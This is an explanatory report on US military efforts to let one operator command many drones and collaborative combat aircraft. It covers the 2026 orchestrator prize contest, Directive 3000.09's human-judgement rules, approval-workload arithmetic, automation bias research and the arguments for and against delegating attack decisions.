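After taking over Replicator, DAWG restarted work on the control software with a contest. On 13 January 2026, DAWG, DIU and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets a person command many kinds of machine through speech, text or touch. DIU's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), defines the software's job as translating a commander's intent into "machine execution".

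Companies had until 25 January to apply. The contest proceeds in rounds called sprints, each harder than the last, and a company that fails one is out. Those that succeed work alongside military operators and can move straight to further contracts. This format gets rid of weak products quickly, which suits a department that had already spent two years on the problem. But no new company can join after the first sprint begins, even if it has a better idea.

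General Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted operators to give orders in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also wanted them always to understand what the system was doing and why, and he wanted attacks to happen faster. The last two aims conflict, because understanding why sixty drones have changed their plan takes time, and faster attacks leave the operator less of it. The announcement set no minimum number of drones per operator and no standard for how well the operator had to understand them.

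The contest was still running ten months later. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the department announced it had "advanced" the program, which would let one operator direct a mixed fleet. Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who helps run Project Agincourt, said the software would reduce operators' workload. The department gave neither a number of drones nor workload measurements, and will publish the results when the contest ends.

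By then, responsibility for the software was shifting again. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth had created a single manager for uncrewed systems that summer, a post Strasiser now also holds. The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* a memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser promised to nominate its first commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

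A single command could help with the problem that defeated Replicator's early software, because it could refuse to buy any drone that does not work with the chosen orchestrator. In 2024, DIU had to persuade services that were each running their own purchases. But a single command could also leave the whole force dependent on one product, with the same risk of a shared fault as in the CCA fleet.

### Language models as interpreters

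Large language models suit the first step of group tasking because they are good at turning ordinary speech into structured instructions. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, so speaking is better than typing. It reports that the company Primordial has tested voice-operated drones with Army special operators.

OpenAI was one of several well-known AI companies involved in the contest. It partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). People familiar with the arrangement said OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, choose targets or connect to weapons. The Decoder reports that one of the partners was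 Applied Intuition and that several defence officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translation.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also applied. At the time, the company was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on the military's use of its technology. According to The Decoder, its proposal went a little further than translation, since Claude would also have helped to coordinate the drones. The proposal excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions, and people could have monitored the system and shut it down. The Pentagon did not select Anthropic and instead chose SpaceX and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, along with OpenAI's two partners.

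These reports rely mostly on people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in February and March 2026. The companies' roles may have changed since then, and the department named no competitors in its November announcement.

Limiting a language model to translation removes the most dangerous uses, but its mistakes can still do harm. "Cover the bridge" could mean watch it, protect it or be ready to fire at it. If the model picks the wrong meaning, the drones may carry out the wrong order even when every later step works perfectly. A model that translates 99 per cent of orders correctly has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred orders.

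The obvious safeguard is to show the commander the translated order on a map before any drone moves. This would catch a search area on the wrong side of a river. It works less well for conditions that are hard to draw, such as "unless you see civilians", and a commander in a hurry may accept the map without studying it.

Breaking Defense identifies a second difficulty. The software must turn the words into a detailed plan for several types of machine, such as aerial drones that protect robot boats, and adapt the plan as new information comes in. This may be harder than translation, and it is what ACT was supposed to do in 2024. A better way to give the software commands does not by itself improve its planning.

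### Three drones, four drones and "dozens"

In the clearest official demonstration so far, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four first-person-view drones towards a row of inflatable tanks on 8 January 2026. A pilot normally steers this kind of drone through video goggles. Some of the four carried plastic explosives, and one acted as a "leader". DefenseScoop (2026) reports that officials called it the first drone swarm on American soil to use live explosives.

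Auterion, a drone software company, describes a similar test in Florida that month. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, the company says a single operator used its software on 13 January to send three armed drones against three targets at the same time. Three armed drones and an unarmed leader would make four, so this may be the same demonstration reported with a different date, or a repeat of it.

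Either way, the test showed that one person can direct a small coordinated attack with real warheads. The task was much easier than the job planned for Replicator. Inflatable tanks do not move, hide or shoot back, and three or four drones are about as many as the earlier studies found one person could handle separately. But the software let the three drones strike together, which is difficult for someone steering them one at a time.

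The Florida test was connected with Swarm Forge, a project of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to find swarm technology that can locate and destroy targets. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the office planned to test companies' swarms in June at an event called Crucible. No results appear to be public.

Swarm Aero, one of the three ACT companies, makes the largest recent claim. In a press release carried by AI Magazine, its chief executive says that one operator planned and commanded a mission with "dozens" of different machines at a Navy experiment in Key West, Florida. The Navy was looking for ways to patrol large areas of sea with few ships. The reported mission comes closer to Replicator's original aim than the attack on inflatable tanks, because it used different types of machines in more than one domain.

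The company did not say exactly how many machines the "dozens" included, how often the operator had to step in, or how many other people were looking after the machines. A patrol boat can also usually wait a few minutes for instructions without much harm, since most of the sea is empty most of the time. If the claim is true, it shows that one person can direct a large mixed group when few decisions are urgent.

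## What human approval covers when one person supervises many

Pentagon policy requires armed machines to allow for human judgement, but it does not limit how many of them one person may supervise. The Air Force intends for a human to approve every attack, but a pilot with eight CCAs could do so without having time to examine each one. How much an approval covers depends on how often the pilot receives requests and how much the software determines before sending them.

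### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and Hicks approved the 2023 version seven months before she launched Replicator. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

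That phrase survived the 2023 revision unchanged. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts it among the ambiguities that the Pentagon could have resolved in the revision but didn't. The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". Vague wording can be useful, because a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile can't exercise the same judgement as a commander planning a raid a day ahead. But it also leaves each programme to work out how much judgement is enough.

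The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive calls these "operator-supervised", but they still count as autonomous.

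Under the Air Force's plan for the first CCAs, the pilot selects the target and the CCA fires the missile, which fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Software on such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to select. The operator can select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of one model.

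Only autonomous weapons need approval from the top of the Pentagon. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or request more input if it can't. The review also applies to weapons that have both an autonomous mode and a mode in which a person selects the targets, so adding an autonomous mode to a CCA would trigger it even if pilots normally selected the targets.

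Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, mainly supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles by shooting at equipment rather than people. A CCA that automatically shot down missiles heading for its fighter might qualify. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive only sets out when a weapon needs extra scrutiny, as Lawfare explains, though many people believe it bans certain weapons. The Air Force's stated position is stricter. General Kunkel said in January 2025 that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The statement carries weight because of his post, but it is not a rule. It also doesn't exclude a drone whose pilot approves each attack after a two-second glance, because such a drone is not fully autonomous.

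The directive's policy rules and review criteria do not limit the number of machines per person or set a minimum time for a decision, but a few requirements bear on the ratio indirectly. Trained operators must be able to understand the displays readily, and the services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers must also verify that tests have shown that its displays, tactics and training allow that judgement. A strict reviewer could reject a ratio of eight machines per operator on those grounds. But a purely semi-autonomous CCA would not go through that review, so the Air Force would largely settle the ratio itself.

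Outsiders cannot tell which weapons have gone through the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service lists whether Replicator is consistent with the directive as an open question for Congress.

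### An update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives only general instructions for the update. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. If the new directive relied on controllability instead, a person with a working stop button might satisfy it without having examined any individual attack. There is no public evidence that the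 Pentagon plans this.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes his warning of friendly fire and civilian harm. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a narrower update of the definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

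The 2026 defence act includes a section on notifying Congress of waivers to the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section gives legislators a better chance of learning when the Pentagon skips the review, but it does not change the directive.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, proposing to write the review into law and spell out what human judgement requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

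The manual-control rule could be a problem for CCAs because Anduril deliberately built the FQ-44 without a stick and throttle for a remote pilot. The report's requirements do not specify how many systems one person may control. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the text's sponsors are trying to attach conditions to autonomous weapons rather than stop them.

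### The approval load

Suppose each aircraft asks the pilot for one decision every 120 seconds, and the pilot needs 20 seconds to examine it properly. These are round numbers for illustration. With N aircraft, the share of the pilot's time that approvals take up is:

Share of time = N × 20 / 120

| Aircraft | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait before the pilot starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
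| 2 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 133% | Keeps growing, faster |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula, share × 20 / (2 × (1 − share)), which assumes that requests arrive at random and that the pilot takes them in order. The fifth aircraft adds only 17 percentage points to the pilot's workload but more than doubles the wait, so a pilot whose workload looks manageable may already be responding too slowly for combat.

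The fan-out formula also gives a limit of six aircraft, because each has a neglect time of 100 seconds between 20-second examinations (100 / 20 + 1 = 6). Eight aircraft would send 40 requests in ten minutes, but the pilot can examine only 30 in that time, leaving ten unexamined.

A fighter pilot also has to fly and fight. If that takes half the pilot's time, supervising three aircraft takes the other half. Performance tends to fall when a person is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that level, this pilot can supervise only one aircraft, as in the F-22 tests.

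The example assumes that every request takes the same time to review, but a change of altitude might take two seconds to approve and a shot at a distant contact two minutes. The Air Force has not published how often a CCA will request a decision from its pilot. If each aircraft does so once every ten minutes, a pilot with no other work could examine every request from eight aircraft in 27 per cent of the available time.

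### Ways to lighten the load

The simplest way for a pilot to supervise more aircraft is to approve requests faster. With eight aircraft, the pilot has to cut each examination to 15 seconds to keep up, and to about 10 seconds to spend less than 70 per cent of the time on examinations. A better display could save that time without any loss. But if the pilot saves it by reading the label "enemy" without looking at the radar track behind it, the software has taken over identifying the target.

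ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for lethal attacks by autonomous weapons. Such a rule would in effect limit how many aircraft one person could supervise. If the law gave a person at least 20 seconds to examine each attack, and each aircraft proposed one every two minutes, one person could lawfully supervise at most six aircraft. One objection is that some attacks cannot wait 20 seconds because the defender may be killed in that time.

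Group approval lets a pilot authorise several attacks with one decision. If the software bundles eight requests into two groups of four, and the pilot spends 30 seconds on each group, approvals take up half of the pilot's time. Spending 30 seconds on each request separately would take more time than the pilot has. The directive allows an operator to select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as one target group, but, as with group tasking for drones, software fills in the details, here by determining which contacts belong to the group. If it labels each aircraft correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, nearly one in five groups of four will contain a mistake, and the pilot will have less time per aircraft to find it than with individual approvals.

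A pilot could also approve attacks in advance, for example by telling the CCAs to fire at any military aircraft that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes. That takes one decision, however many aircraft cross the line. The pilot sets the conditions, and the software decides whether a contact meets them. Under the directive this would probably make the CCA an autonomous weapon, because "any military aircraft that crosses the line" is not a discrete group that the operator has selected. The approval can also go out of date. A CCA flies 162 kilometres in ten minutes at 270 metres a second, and if it loses its link in that time, the pilot may be unable to withdraw the approval.

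Full delegation lets the software select and attack targets while the pilot watches and can veto. It differs from ordinary approval when the pilot runs out of time. With eight aircraft, the pilot in the example can examine six of every eight proposed attacks. The other two wait if attacks need approval, but go ahead if they need only the absence of a veto, so a quarter of the attacks take place without anyone having examined them. The screen and the pilot could be the same in both cases. Whether the pilot or the software decides those attacks depends on whether the designer has the system hold or carry out a proposal the pilot hasn't answered.

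The alternative is to give four of the eight aircraft to a second operator, which would bring each person's share down to 67 per cent without giving the software any more authority. This is the one remedy that the shortage of pilots and the Air Force's plans for small CCA units make difficult.

### Busy, trusting and bored operators

An experiment with US Navy personnel supports the 70 per cent figure. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 participants redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles towards urgent targets while also doing other tasks. Participants with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had significantly worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that operators being busy 70 per cent of the time was a valid threshold for predicting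 such a decline, and that planners could use it to estimate how many people a system needs.

The study's conditions favoured a high ratio of missiles to operators, because the missiles flew themselves and the participants sat at a desk. If the Defense Intelligence Agency review based its limit of 16 on this cruise-missile experiment, the limit is too high, because performance had already fallen at 16 missiles. The 70 per cent threshold is a rule of thumb that a good pilot may sometimes exceed safely, but it gives planners a reason to leave some of an operator's time unscheduled.

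People may accept what the software suggests even when they have enough time to check it. Researchers call this automation bias. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite better evidence.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of an aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they had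 been told that the gauges were fully reliable.

A newer study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), examined lethal decisions in a simulated drone mission. Volunteers saw a quick series of images and had to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each answer at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, which made their performance substantially worse.

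These percentages don't apply directly to fighter pilots. The volunteers had no military training and nothing at stake, and a pilot whose CCA gives random advice would soon stop listening to it. Experience with AI also seems to matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This is a good argument for training units before they receive their drones.

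Trained crews can make the same error when lives are at stake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes, including a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. It also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the Patriot crew had waited. The Patriot crew had formal authority to decide whether to fire, but little time and little reason to doubt the classification.

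Having too little to do causes a different problem for operators. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) gave British air force cadets a task that resembled watching an early radar screen. For two hours, they watched a pointer move around a blank dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

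Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) found something similar with simulated drones in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Volunteers supervised several highly automated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The volunteers were distracted almost half the time. Some still coped well. One of the best performers was distracted for nearly a third of the session but checked the screen at regular intervals. Ground operators watching a long patrol are most at risk from boredom, since a fighter pilot in combat is unlikely to be bored.

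The two problems can affect the same person within an hour. An operator with a veto over eight patrolling aircraft may do nothing for 50 minutes while seeing evidence that the software is usually right, and then receive eight proposed attacks at once. Longer neglect times make a high control ratio possible, but they also make this pattern more likely.

### Filters, rankings and defaults

Software can settle much of a decision before the pilot sees it. Suppose a CCA's radar picks up 30 contacts. The software hides 18 that fall below a confidence threshold, ranks the other 12, highlights the first and recommends a missile for it. A pilot who then presses "approve" has selected the target, as the directive requires, but from a list that someone else's rules had already cut by more than half.

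General Cropsey has warned that CCAs could overwhelm people with data, so some filtering is unavoidable. A high threshold for displaying a contact may hide a real enemy, while a low one fills the screen with airliners and decoys. The engineer who sets the threshold months before the flight has to judge which mistake is worse without knowing which will matter more that day.

Rankings involve similar judgements. Sorting by distance puts a single fighter 30 kilometres away above four bombers 80 kilometres away, while sorting by the damage each could do might put the bombers first. A pilot with a minute can compare the two groups, but one with five seconds will probably choose whichever is at the top.

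The software's default response when a request times out matters most when the pilot is busiest. It might fire, hold fire or repeat the request. If it repeats the request until the pilot agrees, a tired or overloaded pilot may eventually agree just to clear the screen. The directive offers some protection by requiring that displays make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and that relevant people be able to audit and explain the technology. It does not specify how much of the underlying data the pilot must see.

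Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, discusses the risks that worry him in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The interviewer summarises them as less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, uses a fictional story to show how this could happen. An army's algorithms scan satellite images for a month and flag twelve unusual sites as potential targets, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Analysts then have to work from that list. The story shows how the process works, but not how often it fails. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a related point about speed at a hearing in September.

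CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that handles a target from detection to attack as a weapon system. This would close a gap in the directive, which focuses on what a weapon does after someone activates it. A program that finds and ranks targets for a human would then face scrutiny even if a person always launched the attack. Deciding which systems to include would be difficult, since weather forecasts and maps also inform attacks, and every added system needs someone to review it.

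The Pentagon is short of those people too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing GAO, that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the plan, so these delays leave weapon developers with less guidance on how to comply. The office that oversees realistic weapons testing may also shrink, since its proposed 2027 budget was two-thirds lower, according to the Arms Control Association.

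Frequent software updates make the shortage worse. The directive requires testing after each change to ensure critical safety features still work. For autonomous weapons, it also requires a new senior review if the algorithms become substantially different from the approved ones. Jensen wants overnight updates for CCAs, so someone would have to decide each time whether the new version ranks targets differently enough to require a new review. If there are too few testers to check, the programmer who made the change in effect decides that no review is needed.

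### The case for delegating

Commanders have always delegated decisions to kill. The leader of a four-aircraft formation does not approve every shot the other three pilots take, and an army commander may give an order in the morning and learn in the evening how hundreds of soldiers carried it out. One argument is that a pilot who sets a CCA's task and limits is delegating in the same way, and that requiring a person to examine every attack would hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to people.

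The comparison with a human wingman is fair on workload but weaker on responsibility, because a wingman has legal duties of their own and can refuse an unlawful order. When a CCA attacks the wrong aircraft, responsibility has to fall on the person who sent it, the commander who approved its use or the people who built and tested it. The directive makes those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons answerable for using them with appropriate care. It is hard to hold a pilot to that duty if the approval screen gave them no reasonable chance to spot the mistake.

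Missiles are a closer precedent. Many air-to-air missiles use their own radar to find the target in the last part of their flight, after the pilot has turned away. The directive treats even a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile can detect only the chosen target. So the Pentagon already accepts that software will complete an attack unsupervised.

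Firing a missile and approving a CCA's actions in advance differ in how long the software operates on its own. When a missile arrives after 40 seconds, the situation the pilot saw at launch probably still holds. A CCA on a half-hour patrol flies 486 kilometres, and almost everything may change in that time. Advance approval is therefore much like firing a missile when it covers the next minute in a small area, but not when it covers the next half-hour over a wide area.

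Limits on time and place can narrow the gap. A person can permit a CCA to fire only inside a box on the map and only for five minutes. Working software applies such limits every time, unaffected by anger or fear. The setting also helps. Sari (2026) notes that militaries have so far used weapons that select their own targets mainly against enemy missiles, military aircraft and similar targets, in places with few civilians. Air combat over the ocean fits that description better than a drone attack in a town, although Sari expects machine learning to spread such weapons to more kinds of target. A box also limits only where a CCA fires, so the CCA could still fire on a mislabeled aircraft inside it.

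More time for human judgement does not guarantee a better decision either. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members believed it was a fighter descending towards them, while the ship's computer correctly recorded that it was climbing. Better use of the ship's software might have saved the airliner, but more doubt about the software involved might have saved the Tornado in 2003, so a rule that always favoured the person or always favoured the machine would have been wrong in one of these cases.

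Good automation can also increase a person's effective authority. Suppose six of the eight requests in each two-minute round concern routes, fuel and sensors, and only two concern attacks. If the software handles the six by itself, a pilot who spends 70 per cent of the time on requests has 42 seconds for each attack, about twice the 20 seconds in the original example. DARPA's swarm commander could manage a hundred robots partly because the software never sent requests about batteries. The same argument supports Kunkel's claim about simple autonomy.

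In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave people running several uncrewed vehicles a software assistant that recommended two plans for each mission. The assistant's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because it lacked information such as the commander's intent. When it explained more of its reasoning, people made better decisions about whether to follow it, without taking longer or reporting more workload. The missions did not involve a missile heading for the operator, but the study shows that designers can make approvals more meaningful without making them slower, at least when operators have time to read the explanation.

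The benefit depends on whether the software correctly identifies the requests that matter. A change of route is routine over open water, but it can determine the outcome of an attack if it takes a CCA out of missile range or leaves a crewed fighter exposed. If the software classes that change as routine, the pilot will have 42 seconds to consider each shot but will not have approved the route that determines which shots are possible.
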